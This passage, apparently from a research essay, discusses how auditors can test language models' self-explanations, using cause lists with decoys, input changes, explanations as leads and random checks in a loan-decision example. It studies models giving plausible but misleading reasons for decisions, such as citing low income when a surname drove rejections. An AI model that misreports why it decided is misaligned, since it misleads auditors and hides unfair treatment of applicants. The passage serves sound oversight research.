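A list of possible causes can help, as it did with the activation oracles, when the model has information it does not mention. Torrielli and colleagues cite earlier work on safety tasks in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check. However, a model may choose an item only because the auditor offered it, and it cannot choose a cause that nobody thought to include. The list should have an "other" option and some decoys, such as a field that does not appear in the file. If the model chooses the decoys as often as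 the surname, its choice of the surname is weak evidence that the surname was a cause.

Auditors should also reward "I cannot tell", for the reasons given earlier about guessing. If a model gives an ordinary but wrong reason instead, auditors may close a case that should have stayed open. Developers would still have to check that the model says "I cannot tell" in the right cases, because that answer can become a default too.

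The best remedy is to change the suspected cause and run the decision again, which doesn't require the model's explanation. For something in the file, such as a surname, this takes one extra run per decision, or several if the model's answers vary. Causes inside the network are much harder to test because, as Šekrst and Geld note, circuit tracing takes a lot of human work for every prompt.

### Explanations as leads

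Auditors who test a model's decisions by changing its inputs need some idea of what to change. For a file with 15 facts, changing each one separately takes 15 runs, and changing every pair takes another 105. For 1,000 decisions, that comes to 120,000 runs, not counting tests for causes outside the file. Asking the model for an explanation takes one run and may show which facts to test first.

The best argument for using self-explanations is that they can supply leads, even if most of them are defaults. A lead only has to be right often enough to justify the work of checking it. Unusual explanations are the most valuable because a prior rarely produces them. For example, some descriptions pointed to a Russian user, though nothing in the prompt made that likely. This gave the researchers a reason to look for a cause, and they found one in the training data.

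Explanations can also be useful when the common reason is usually the true one. As described earlier, they help predict what a model will do in similar cases, including when it makes predictions about people's health and income. Such explanations are enough for a developer who wants a rough idea of how a model makes ordinary decisions.

Mayne and colleagues also examined which changes to a person's details went with misleading explanations when models predicted whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. Explanations were about 1.4 times as likely to mislead every predictor when education changed, and 1.25 times as likely when occupation changed. Changes in sex, race or age made no difference. This counts against the idea that the models were mainly hiding social bias in this task. But the result may partly reflect how little these traits influenced the predictions, because a detail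 that rarely affects a model's answers will also rarely make its explanations misleading.

Leads are much less useful for showing that nothing is wrong. If a certain cause never appears in a model's explanations, auditors will never uncover it by following them up. Auditors therefore also need to test some files at random. In the loan example, changing the surname in 50 randomly chosen files would reveal about five improper rejections, even if low income was the stated reason every time.
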